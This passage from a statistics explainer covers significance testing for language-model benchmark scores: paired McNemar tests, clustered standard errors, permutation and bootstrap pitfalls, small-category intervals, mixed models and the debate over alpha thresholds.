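A more serious limit is that the Friedman test here treats the models, not the questions, as the sample. Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that the gaps between languages are systematic and not sampling noise. But all seven models answered the same questions, and some of the benchmarks use different questions in different languages. If the Tamil questions were harder than the Hindi ones by chance, every model would score lower on Tamil, and the test would reject the null hypothesis even if the models were equally capable in both languages. The result is good evidence that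 the models tend to score lower in the same languages. Ruling out luck in the choice of questions would require a test on the answers to individual questions.

Uppadhyay and colleagues also sorted the languages into five tiers by available resources and compared the tiers with a Kruskal–Wallis test, a rank-based omnibus test for separate groups. Average scores rose from 42% in the lowest tier to 70% in the highest. For knowledge and understanding tasks, the test statistic was 1,243.89 and the p-value about 10⁻²⁶⁷. The statistic cannot exceed the number of scores minus one, so the test must have used at least 1,245 scores, from only 63 languages. Scores from the same language tend to be similar, which violates the test's assumption of independence, so the p-value greatly exaggerates the strength of the evidence.

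### Two models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, the most useful information is how often both were right on the same question, which their total scores don't show.

| | Law | History |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 59 | 72 |
| Only A right | 5 | 6 |
| Only B right | 15 | 8 |
| Neither right | 21 | 14 |

Miller recommends subtracting the two models' scores on each question and treating the differences as a single sample. On the 100 law questions, the difference (B minus A) is 1 on 15, −1 on 5 and 0 on 80, so the mean is 0.10. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19, so the paired standard error is √(0.19/100), or 4.4 points. The 95% interval for B's lead is about 1 to 19 points.

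McNemar's test uses the same differences to test whether the two true accuracies are equal. If they are, then when only one model gets a question right, it is equally likely to be either model. In law there are 20 such questions, known as discordant pairs, and B got 15 of them right. The chance of 15 or more heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin is 0.0207, and doubling it for a two-sided test gives p = 0.041. The calculation doesn't use the 80 questions that both models got right or both got wrong.

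An analyst who ignored the pairing and applied the two-proportion z-test to 74 and 64 would get p = 0.13. The standard error for that comparison is 6.5 points, because it treats the difficulty of the questions as a separate source of luck for each model. Pairing removes the part that the models share. In terms of the two standard errors and the correlation r between the models' scores on individual questions, Miller's formula is

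paired SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

In law the correlation is 0.55. When the two models' standard errors are equal, r is the share of the variance that pairing removes, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. (Miller's own example with a correlation of 0.5 puts the reduction at a third, which seems to be a slip in the arithmetic.)

Totals can't replace question-by-question results. Models A and B could score 64 and 74 while differing on as few as 10 questions, all of which B gets right, or on as many as 62, of which B gets 36 right and A gets 26. The exact p-value would be 0.002 in the first case and about 0.25 in the second. If a paper reports only totals, the unpaired test is the best available, but it will usually understate the evidence for a difference.

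The p-value can depend more on how lopsided the disagreements are than on how many there are. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains McNemar's test with an example in which one method alone is right on 8 of 20 problems and the other alone on 1. The p-value is 0.039, slightly lower than B's in law. In *PriorProof*, a language model alone was right on 15 pairs of proofs and the paper's own measure alone on 8. The lead is seven in both examples, but the p-value in *PriorProof* is 0.21.

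With five or fewer disagreements, the exact McNemar test can't reach significance at an alpha of 0.05, since even a 5–0 split has a p-value of 0.0625. A high p-value also doesn't mean that two sets of answers are alike. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) ran some models twice on the same items. On one set of 18 flawed items, Opus 5 rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, and the test gave p = 1. Yet its verdict changed on 7 of the 18 items. It stopped rejecting four and started rejecting three others, so the total fell by only one.

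McNemar's test has several versions, which can lead to different decisions. The original version is z = (b − c)/√(b + c), where b is the number of questions that only the first model got right and c is the number that only the second got right. For law, z is 10/√20 = 2.24, which gives a p-value of 0.025. A second version applies a continuity correction, subtracting 1 from the difference before dividing, and gives a p-value of 0.044. The mid-p version of the exact test gives 0.027.

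Fagerland and colleagues compared these versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and an alpha of 5%. The false positive rate averaged 2.0% for the exact test and 1.9% for the corrected version. The mid-p version averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. The original version averaged 4.3% and exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but its highest rate was 5.4%. Many scenarios had accuracies close to 0 or 100%, so the average rates in a typical study would be closer to 5%. In one of their medical examples, with 16 disagreements one way and 6 the other, the exact test gives p = 0.053 and the original version gives p = 0.033.

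They advise against ever reporting the exact or the corrected version, but evaluations of language models still use both. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), for instance, applies the corrected version to comparisons among 19 models. A significant result from a conservative test like these is still sound, but a p-value slightly above 0.05 may only reflect the choice of version.

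All versions of McNemar's test need a single right-or-wrong result per question. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark that requires models to identify an entity, look up its properties and calculate with them, ran every model three times on 268 questions and counted a question as right if at least two of the three answers were right. Claude Opus 4.6 (20.1%) differed significantly from GPT-5.2 (10.6%, p < 0.001), but not from Gemini Flash (18.4%, p = 0.243). A majority vote changes what the test measures, because a model gets no credit for a question it answers correctly in only one of the three runs. Miller's paired standard error also works with fractional scores, so it can use each question's average over the runs.

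Some papers apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to right-or-wrong scores. This test discards the questions with no difference, ranks the rest by the size of the difference, and compares the ranks of the positive differences with those of the negative ones. With right-or-wrong scores, all the remaining differences are the same size and get the same rank, so the test is equivalent to the original version of McNemar's test. For law, that rank is 10.5 and the statistic is (15 − 5)/√20 = 2.24.

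Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, used the signed-rank test to compare question formats. They rewrote 300 mathematics problems and 300 deduction problems as short-answer, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The formats are categories, but each problem appears in all of them, so a paired test is right even for a single model. One model, Gemma, solved 58.7% of the mathematics problems in short-answer form. In true-or-false form it scored 98.3% when the correct answer was "true" and 10.0% when it was "false". Both scores are too far from the short-answer score for the differences to be chance, but the differences mostly reflect a tendency to answer "true".

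### The difference of differences

Testing whether B's lead is larger in law than in history combines a paired comparison within each category with an unpaired one between them. In history, only B is right on 8 questions and only A on 6. The mean difference is 0.02 and its variance is 0.14 − 0.0004 = 0.1396. The law and history questions are separate samples, so the variances of the two leads add up:

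SE = √(0.19/100 + 0.1396/100) = 0.057

z = (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.057 = 1.39

The p-value is 0.16. If the analyst ignored the pairing and added the variances of all four scores, the standard error would be 8.7 points instead of 5.7, and the p-value would be 0.36.

Statistical software usually presents this test as an interaction term in a regression. In a logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, the formula is

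log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × B + β₂ × law + β₃ × (B × law)

Here the variable B is 1 for model B's answers and 0 for model A's, and law is 1 for law questions and 0 for history questions. The coefficient β₁ is model B's lead in history, in log-odds, and β₃ is its extra lead in law. Model B's odds of a right answer are 1.13 times model A's in history and 1.60 times in law. Dividing 1.60 by 1.13 gives 1.42, whose natural logarithm, 0.35, is β₃.

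By default, such a regression treats the 400 answers as independent, which gives β₃ a misleading standard error of 0.46 and p-value of 0.45. If the analyst tells the software which answers belong to the same question, the standard error drops to 0.31 and the p-value to 0.25. This p-value still differs from the 0.16 given by the test in percentage points, because the null hypothesis is now that B's lead is equal across categories in odds rather than in points. An ordinary linear regression with the same terms, and with the answers grouped by question, exactly reproduces the test in points, with β₃ = 0.08 and a standard error of 0.057.

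### Permutation tests

A permutation test uses shuffling instead of a standard error formula. To compare history and law for model A, the analyst pools the 200 results, randomly assigns 100 to "history" and the rest to "law", and calculates the gap. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how large the gap tends to be when the labels are unrelated to accuracy. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap of at least 14 points in either direction.

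With right-or-wrong scores, shuffling only reproduces the exact tests. Going through every possible shuffle would give Fisher's p-value of 0.042. For a paired comparison, the analyst randomly swaps the two models' results within each question, which leads to McNemar's exact p-value of 0.041. Shuffling is more useful for measures without a simple formula, such as partial credit or an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. It also works for the difference of differences, where the analyst shuffles only the category labels and keeps both models' results with each law or history question.

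But shuffling the labels tests a stricter null hypothesis than the analyst usually has in mind. It assumes that the two categories are alike in every respect, including how often the models disagree. Suppose instead that only the averages are equal. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of questions in the two categories, and v₁ and v₂ the variances of the results on individual questions. The gap between the two averages has a true variance of v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂. Shuffling mixes the two groups, and the formulas in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) imply that the shuffled gaps have a variance of v₁/n₂ + v₂/n₁ in large samples, with each category's variance divided by the other category's number of questions.

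If both categories have 100 questions, as in the invented benchmark, this makes no difference. Suppose instead that law has 400 questions and history has 100, that the models disagree on 10% of the law questions and 40% of the history questions, and that they are equally accurate within each category. The true standard error of the difference of differences is 6.5 points, but the standard error of the shuffled values is 4.5 points. At an alpha of 0.05, the test would wrongly find an interaction about 18% of the time. If the disagreement rates were reversed, it would do so about 0.4% of the time, but it would miss many real interactions.

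DiCiccio and colleagues propose correcting the shuffling test by dividing the statistic by its standard error, both in the real data and in every shuffle. The resulting ratio follows nearly the same bell curve whatever the variances are, so the real value can be fairly compared with the shuffled ones. They tested this with a simulated classifier that missed 10% of positive cases in each of two groups. Each group had 200 cases, but about 160 were positive in one and 40 in the other. At an alpha of 5%, plain shuffling rejected the true null hypothesis 12.2% of the time, and the version with division 4.9%. The bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data with replacement, rejected it 10.8% of the time. In another simulation, FairTest, an existing package that shuffles without dividing, rejected a true null hypothesis 75% of the time.

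Plain shuffling is enough to test the difference between two accuracies. As DiCiccio and colleagues point out, accuracy determines the variance of right-or-wrong results, so categories with equal accuracies also have equal variances. In their toolbox, meval, Sutariya and Petersen divide each difference by its standard error so that one method covers every measure. Estimating the standard error in each shuffle can be slow, so meval uses a formula wherever one exists.

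### Small categories

Many categories have far fewer than 100 questions. Bowyer and colleagues mention FrontierMath, a set of around 300 research-level mathematics problems in 23 categories, some of which had fewer than three problems. They add that even in a large benchmark, the sample for a claim about one subtask includes only the questions in that subtask.

One simulation study tested how often different types of interval contain the true accuracy on benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. It drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100% and generated 200 sets of results for each accuracy and benchmark size, 80,000 in total. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval, based on the normal distribution, contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Under the same assumptions, the rate works out at about 77% for 10 questions and 50% for 3. Bootstrap intervals also fell well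 short of 95%.

These averages include many accuracies close to 0 or 100%, where the bell curve fits worst. For a category of 100 questions, the usual interval contains the true accuracy 94% of the time when that accuracy is 64%, but only 88% of the time when it is 95%. The usual interval is therefore acceptable for the six categories of the invented benchmark, but not for a category of the same size that a model answers almost perfectly.

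On a 20-question test, the interval has zero width if a model answers every question correctly, just as it would at 100 out of 100. If the model answers 18 correctly, the interval runs from 77% to 103%. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in results from a 20-question test in which models had to spell out strings of letters using 26 tools, one for each letter.

The Wilson interval avoids them by a small change in the calculation. The usual interval takes the standard error from the observed score. Wilson's contains every accuracy p that a z-test would not reject, using the standard error that p itself implies. Solving for p gives, for an observed score s on n questions and z = 1.96,

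(s + z²/2n ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a perfect score, the lower end simplifies to n/(n + z²), which is 20/23.84 or 84% for 20 questions. The interval's centre lies closer to 50% than the score does, which stops the interval from shrinking to zero width or extending past 100%.

| Method | 18 of 20 right | 20 of 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| Usual interval | 77 to 103 | 100 to 100 |
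| Wilson | 70 to 97 | 84 to 100 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 68 to 99 | 83 to 100 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 70 to 97 | 84 to 99.9 |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for a single score. The Clopper–Pearson interval, computed from exact binomial probabilities, contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time but tends to be wider than necessary. The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which here treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After r right and w wrong answers, the updated probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + r and 1 + w. The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

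For comparisons they prefer Bayesian methods. With two separate sets of questions, the analyst draws many random accuracies from each beta distribution and subtracts them in pairs. For model A, this gives a probability of about 98.5% that its true accuracy is higher in history than in law. Unlike a p-value, this is a probability about the model's accuracies, though it depends on the prior. For two models on the same questions, they use a more elaborate calculation that also estimates the correlation between the models. In their simulations of small paired benchmarks, the coverage of its intervals was much closer to 95% than that of intervals from the bell curve or the bootstrap. Those simulations evaluated intervals, so they aren't evidence against McNemar's exact test, which keeps the false positive rate below alpha at any sample size.

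The uniform prior can poorly describe what people know, since few would expect a leading model to score 5% in history. When Bowyer and colleagues generated data from narrower ranges of accuracy, the Bayesian intervals for single scores were too wide on small benchmarks, though the problem shrank quickly as the number of questions grew. A more specific prior would narrow the intervals but could bias the result if it were wrong.

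## What happens when questions or answers are not independent?

The tests described so far assume that a model's results on different questions are independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption by design. DROP, RACE and SQuAD ask several questions about each passage of text. MGSM uses the same school mathematics problems in several languages, and GSM-Symbolic has 50 variants of each of 100 problem templates. A model that misreads a passage may get every question on it wrong. Such related questions form a cluster, and treating them as independent usually understates the uncertainty of the score.

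### Clustered standard errors

Miller borrows a correction from the social sciences called the clustered standard error. Write sᵢ for the score on question i and s̄ for the average score. The corrected formula is

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. If a model tends to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If results within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out. At the other extreme, when all results within a cluster are identical, each cluster counts as a single question.

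Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Usual SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its score is only as precise as a score from about 1,000 independent questions, while RACE-H's is as precise as a score from about 2,900.

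If every cluster has m questions, and any two results in a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the score grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

MGSM has ten questions per cluster and a variance ratio of 1.88², or 3.53, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. For RACE-H, which averages 3.3 questions per passage, the same calculation gives about 0.09. For DROP it gives 0.54, but that is probably too high, because passages with many questions raise the ratio more than the average cluster size suggests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports average ratios of 1.4 to 2.1 between the two standard errors in simulations with 250 clusters. The ratio was highest in the setting with the largest clusters and the strongest correlation.

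Suppose that the 100 law questions in the invented benchmark come from 20 legal texts, with five questions each, and that the correlation within a text is 0.3. Model A answers 64% correctly overall, but its chance of answering a question correctly would be about 75% if it got another question on the same text right and 45% if it got that one wrong. The variance of the accuracy estimate grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 100 questions give about as much information as 45 independent ones. The standard error rises from 4.8 to 7.1 points, and the 95% interval widens from 55–73 to 50–78.

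This changes the comparison with history. If the history questions are independent, the standard error of the 14-point gap is √(4.1² + 7.1²) = 8.2 points. The gap is then 1.70 standard errors from zero, and its p-value rises from 0.029 to about 0.09. (Pooling the two categories' accuracy, as the original z-test did, gives 0.085.) If the history questions were clustered in the same way, the p-value would be 0.14. At an alpha of 0.05, an analyst who ignored the shared law texts would wrongly find a difference between two equally hard categories about 12% of the time.

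### Clusters in paired comparisons

To compare two models on the same questions, Miller applies the clustered formula to the differences between their scores. The standard error then depends on how correlated these differences are across related questions. This correlation is often smaller than the correlation between scores, because a text that is hard for both models lowers both scores, and the effect partly cancels in the difference. Even a small correlation can matter. B's lead over A in law has a 95% interval of about 1 to 19 points if the questions are independent, but about 0 to 20 if the differences on questions about the same text have a correlation of 0.1.

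In a fictional example in Miller's paper, one model leads another by 2.7 points on MGSM. The clustered standard error of the lead is 1.7 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.11. Treating the 2,500 questions as independent would give a standard error of about 1.0 points and a p-value below 0.01.

The usual form of McNemar's test does not correct for clustered questions. A permutation test can replace it if the analyst swaps the two models' results for all the questions about a text together, instead of question by question.

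Clustering can also make a comparison more precise. If the categories are the languages of MGSM, each cluster is one problem written in every language. A problem that is hard in English tends to be hard in Bengali too, so its difficulty partly cancels out when accuracy in the two languages is compared. If scores in the two languages have a correlation of 0.28, the variance of the difference in accuracy is 28% smaller than with unrelated questions. The analyst should therefore check whether clusters lie inside the categories, like the law texts, or run across them.

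### Several answers to one question

Language models often give different answers to the same question, so researchers may ask each question several times. If they average K answers to each question before the analysis, Miller's formula for the variance of a score becomes

variance of x across questions / n + average σ² / (n × K)

where x is again the model's chance of answering a question correctly. More answers shrink only the second term, which reflects the randomness in the answers. They show more precisely how the model does on these questions, but nothing about questions outside the benchmark.

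The earlier example, in which x is spread evenly from 0 to 1, shows how quickly the benefit runs out. For a category of 100 questions, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Answers per question | Correct standard error | Standard error if all answers are pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 0.5 |

The last column shows the result of treating ten answers to each of 100 questions as 1,000 separate questions, a mistake called false replication. The resulting standard error is half the correct one, and a 95% interval based on it would contain the true accuracy only about 67% of the time. The ten answers to each question form a cluster, with a correlation of 1/3 in this example. The variance inflation formula gives a factor of 1 + 9/3 = 4, so doubling the standard error corrects it.

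The simplest remedy is to average the answers to each question and then calculate the standard error from the 100 averages. If the questions also share texts, a standard error clustered by text accounts for both kinds of dependence, because all answers to a question belong to the same text.

For multiple-choice questions that a model answers without first writing out its reasoning, Miller suggests scoring the probability that the model gives to the correct option. This removes all the randomness in the answers, so the standard error in the example drops to 2.9 points with a single run. He advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, for the same purpose. On true-or-false questions, a temperature of zero turns a 60% chance of a right answer into 100% and a 40% chance into zero. If the chances were previously spread evenly between zero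 and 100%, the variance across questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error would be back at 5.0 points, and repeating the questions would no longer reduce it.

### Resampling does not add data

Computer-generated resamples can produce false replication too. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Butler, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2025) studied self-reflection, which means prompting a model to reconsider its answer and revise it if necessary. The study tested 32 configurations on 100 problems from the mathematics benchmark Math500. Each configuration combined a model with a number of reflection rounds or a reasoning budget.

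To check significance, they drew 100 bootstrap samples of each configuration's results and calculated the accuracy on each sample. They then used Welch's t-test, which tests for a difference between two averages, to compare these accuracies for every pair of configurations. The difference was significant at the 1% level for 470 of the 496 pairs. So many significant differences are surprising for a test with 100 problems, and they result from the method.

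A t-test divides the gap between two averages by its standard error, which it estimates from the spread of the observations and their number. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of bootstrap accuracies, and B is the number of resamples, the statistic is

t = gap / √((s₁² + s₂²) / B)

The spread of bootstrap accuracies already estimates the standard error of the original accuracy. Dividing by B treats each resample as a new set of problems, although they all reuse the same 100. As B increases, the denominator shrinks towards zero, so almost any gap eventually becomes significant.

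Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, solved 86% of the problems after one round of reflection and 88% after three. The difference has a standard error of 4.8 points, so an ordinary unpaired test gives z = 0.42 and p = 0.67. The t-test on 100 resamples would multiply that statistic by √100, giving about 4.2 and a p-value of about 0.00004. The statistic would be about 1.3 with ten resamples and about 13 with 1,000.

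The method would also produce many false positives. If two configurations had the same true accuracy of 87%, and their results on individual problems had a correlation of 0.5, resampling each one separately would produce a significant difference at the 1% level about 70% of the time. Butler and colleagues also report a Friedman test and follow-up comparisons, in which 71% of the pairs differed significantly. If those tests used the resamples as their observations, they have the same flaw.

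Some of the differences are nevertheless real. Sonnet 3.7 scored 74% without reflection and 86% after one round. An unpaired test gives p = 0.03 for the difference. Butler and colleagues tracked answers across rounds and found that models never changed a correct answer to a wrong one. If that was true here, the first round corrected exactly 12 answers, and McNemar's exact test, which is paired, gives p = 0.0005. The gain of two problems from further reflection has an exact p-value of at least 0.5.

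The bootstrap itself is sound. The analyst can use the standard deviation of the bootstrap gaps directly as the standard error of the gap, ideally with the same problems drawn for both configurations in each resample. More resamples make the estimate of the standard error more stable but don't shrink it.

### Clark's argument about language items

The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy that Clark described can also undermine claims about models in general. In the experiments he criticised, the usual analysis averaged each person's results over the words and then tested the differences across people. This allowed for chance in the choice of people but not of words. If a study compared nouns with verbs and the chosen nouns happened to be easy, nearly everyone would do better on them, and testing more people would only make the false conclusion that nouns are easier more significant.

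Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, compare two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper. One reports a stronger response to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and the other reports a stronger response to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would prefer the second title, but an analysis that treats the words as fixed supports only the first. In a review of 100 imaging experiments, Westfall and colleagues found 63 that used several stimuli and clearly called for generalizing beyond them.

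In a benchmark, the models take the place of the people and the questions that of the words. Suppose that law and history questions are equally hard on average, that each question's chance of a right answer is the same for every model, and that these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Researchers choose 100 questions in each category, calculate each model's accuracy gap between the categories, and apply a t-test to the gaps. At an alpha of 0.05, they would wrongly conclude that one category is harder for models about 29% of the time with 7 models and about 70% of the time with 50.

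Studies of psychological experiments found problems of a similar size. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, showed by simulation that the false positive rate could be at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases. Westfall and colleagues simulated experiments with moderate variation between stimuli. Allowing for that variation reduced the standardised effect by 67% on average with 64 participants and 16 stimuli, but by only 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli.

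Clark's argument has limits because researchers don't always choose items randomly and independently, as Raaijmakers and colleagues pointed out in a reply summarised in slides by Schuurman (2011). If researchers carefully match the items in the two conditions, chance differences between the items have much less influence. A benchmark with the same problems in two languages has this kind of matching, but one with separate law and history questions usually doesn't, so the objection seldom applies to it.

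### Mixed logistic models

A mixed logistic model puts both the category and the variation between items into one equation:

log-odds(correct) = intercept + category effect + random item effect

The category effect is a fixed number to estimate, such as the difference between law and history. The random item effects are the items' individual deviations. The analyst assumes these come from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates its standard deviation, instead of treating the observed items as the only ones of interest. If the standard deviation is 1.5 and a typical item has a 70% chance of a right answer, an item one standard deviation easier has a 91% chance, and an item one standard deviation harder has a 34% chance.

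An "item" here needs more than one scored answer, because a single right or wrong result can't separate a hard item from bad luck. The item can be a question that several models answer, or a text with five questions about it. In their analysis of GSM-Symbolic, Długosz and colleagues used the problem template as the item and found a significant change in accuracy for 8 of 20 models.

The category effect also differs slightly in meaning from a gap between averages, because it compares items at the same point on the bell curve. For model A, the averages in history and law differ by 0.69 in log-odds. If the item effects had a standard deviation of 1.5, the corresponding category effect would be about 0.92. A larger coefficient in a mixed model therefore does not indicate a larger gap in accuracy.

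*A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad, 2026) uses such a model to compare categories. Five language models each wrote one-sentence summaries of the same 90 database queries, which varied in number of steps, type of clause and the error, if any, that the researchers had inserted. The 450 summaries were not independent, because each query had five, so the researchers included a random effect for each query. Queries with one step were significantly easier than those with three, but only when a summary that left out a year counted as wrong.

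Pusch and colleagues also found lower accuracy on queries with contradictory conditions, but the benchmark had only three of these, and they treat the finding as provisional. The mixed model can still produce a p-value for such a small category because it estimates the variation between queries from the whole benchmark. The p-value is reliable only if queries with contradictory conditions vary about as much as the others.

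Leaving out a random effect can substantially change the standard error. Mandujano Reyes used a linear mixed model to compare six language models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With random effects for the 14 subjects but not for the questions, the standard error of the difference between two language models was 1.57 points. Adding random effects for the questions reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from an ordinary paired comparison, because the mixed model then accounted for all six language models having answered the same questions. For right-or-wrong scores, Mandujano Reyes recommends checking a linear model like this against a logistic one or a rank-based test.

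Mandujano Reyes presents the full model as a generalisation of Miller's clustered formula for two language models, but its random effects only let subjects and questions be harder or easier for all language models alike, so they cancel out when one model's score is subtracted from another's. If B is unusually good at certain legal texts, its leads on the questions about each text are correlated, and the full model also doesn't account for this correlation. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains the difference between random intercepts, which shift an item's overall difficulty, and random slopes, which here would let B's lead vary from text to text.

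### Resampling whole clusters

The cluster bootstrap accounts for such patterns without a formula. For A's law score, the analyst draws 20 texts at random with replacement, keeps all five answers for each text, and calculates the accuracy. The standard deviation of the accuracy over several thousand repetitions estimates the clustered standard error, about 7 points in the example. Drawing 100 individual questions instead would ignore which questions share a text and give 4.8 points, the standard error under independence. To compare two models, the analyst keeps both models' answers for each text together.

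Długosz and colleagues used this method with GSM-Symbolic. For each combination of language model and prompt format, they drew 2,000 resamples of 100 templates with replacement, kept each template's original problem and variants together, and refitted the mixed logistic model to each resample. Their p-value is twice the share of estimated effects on the less common side of zero. Unlike the p-value from a t-test on bootstrap accuracies, it settles as the number of resamples grows. The method also allows for templates whose variants are unusually hard compared with the original, even though the fitted model has only a random intercept for each template.

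Both the bootstrap and the clustered formula are less reliable when there are few clusters. With 20 texts of equal size, their usual 95% intervals are about 9% too narrow. Multiplying the standard error by √(20/19) and using 2.09 standard errors instead of 1.96 roughly corrects this. If the 100 law questions came from only four long texts, the bootstrap could draw only 35 different combinations of texts, too few for a reliable interval. With a within-text correlation of 0.3, those 100 questions would provide about as much information as 12 independent ones.

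## Where should the significance threshold be set, and what differences can a category reveal?

Model A's 14-point drop from history to law has a p-value of 0.029. That is significant at an alpha of 0.05 but not at 0.01, so two analysts running the same test on the same scores can reach opposite conclusions. A stricter alpha reduces false positives but makes real differences harder to find, and a category of 100 questions can already reveal only large ones.

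### Where 0.05 came from

The statistician Ronald Fisher popularised the 0.05 threshold in a 1925 textbook. He called it convenient because it corresponds to a deviation of nearly two standard errors, but he didn't want scientists to apply it mechanically. *Justify your alpha* (Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues, 2018) quotes his later remark that "no scientific worker has a fixed level of significance" for all circumstances.

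Fisher's tests had only a null hypothesis. From 1928, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson added an alternative hypothesis, which let researchers calculate the probability of missing a real difference, and so the power of a test. Fisher disliked the idea and, according to Machete (2026) in *Statistical Significance Revisited*, accused the two of mental confusion.

In Neyman and Pearson's approach, alpha is a compromise between false positives and false negatives, and the best choice depends on how harmful each error is. Suppose a firm uses model A for legal questions and may switch to B. It thinks B is equally likely to be as accurate as A or 10 points better, and that the two models disagree on 20% of questions. It will switch only if B is better, so it uses a one-sided test. With 100 questions, the alpha that minimizes expected loss is about 0.13 if a needless switch is as bad as a missed improvement,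 and about 0.016 if it is ten times as bad. With 600 questions, these values fall to about 0.003 and 0.0008, because a test that large would rarely miss a 10-point lead even at a strict threshold.

### The case for 0.005

In 2017, Daniel Benjamin and 71 co-authors proposed lowering the default alpha from 0.05 to 0.005. Benjamin, Esarey and colleagues (2017) explain in *Questions and Answers* that the new threshold would apply only to relationships that multiple studies have not yet demonstrated. Results with p-values between 0.005 and 0.05, such as A's drop from history to law, would count as "suggestive".

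The main argument concerns how many rejections are false. Let φ be the share of tested null hypotheses that are true, and 1 − β the power of the tests. The share of false rejections among all rejections is then

αφ / (αφ + (1 − β)(1 − φ))

Suppose researchers test 1,100 differences, of which 1,000 are really zero and 100 are not, and their tests have 80% power. At an alpha of 0.05, they will reject 50 true null hypotheses and find 80 real differences, so 38% of their rejections will be false. At 0.005, they will reject 5 true null hypotheses, and if they still find 80 real differences, 6% of their rejections will be false.

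But power stays at 80% only if the researchers collect about 70% more data. With the same data, power drops to 50%, so they find 50 real differences instead of 80, and 9% of their rejections are false. The table shows the same calculation for tests that start with less power.

| Power at 0.05 | False rejections at 0.05 | Power at 0.005, same data | False rejections at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 38% | 50% | 9% |
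| 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 71% | 5% | 52% |

The lower alpha reduces the share of rejections that are false in every row, because power falls by a smaller factor than alpha does. Machete found the same pattern across several effect sizes and base rates. But the last row has too few questions for a stricter alpha to be enough. Even at 0.005, about half of the rejections are false, and the tests find only about 5 of the 100 real differences.

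The other argument is that a p-value near 0.05 is weak evidence. It relies on the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under the alternative hypothesis than under the null. Under assumptions that Benjamin and his co-authors consider reasonable, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 2.5 to 3.4, and a p-value of 0.005 corresponds to about 14 to 26. If there is one real difference for every ten null ones, the null hypothesis is still about three times as probable as the alternative after a result at p = 0.05. One common upper limit for the Bayes factor, 1/(−e × p × ln p), is 3.6 for the history-law gap.

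### Justify the threshold, or drop it

Lakens and colleagues agree that 0.05 shouldn't be a universal threshold, but they don't want to replace it with another one. They question the evidence that a lower threshold would make findings more reliable. In a large project that repeated published psychology experiments, 23 of 47 findings with an original p-value below 0.005 replicated (49%), compared with 11 of 45 findings with p-values between 0.005 and 0.05 (24%). The difference between the two rates has a p-value of 0.015, which is only suggestive by the proposal's own standard. Part of the gap could also come from researchers trying different analyses until the p-value fell below 0.05.

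They also object that the assumed base rate has no clear meaning. One real difference per ten null ones could describe all of science, a single field or one researcher's ideas, and the data for estimating it are poor. The same uncertainty affects benchmarks. If half of the differences that researchers test were real, only 6% of rejections would be false at an alpha of 0.05 and 80% power. Machete adds that the formula uses the same power for every real difference, although large differences are much easier to detect than small ones.

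A lower alpha also leaves researchers with less money and time for replications, because each original study needs 70% more data. For benchmarks, that could mean paying experts to write and check more questions. Lakens and colleagues recommend that researchers choose alpha by weighing its drawbacks and benefits, and explain their choice before they collect data. An analyst who has already seen p = 0.029 can easily find reasons for an alpha of 0.05. The chosen alpha could be higher or lower than 0.05. Geneticists use a far lower threshold, but mainly because they run so many tests.

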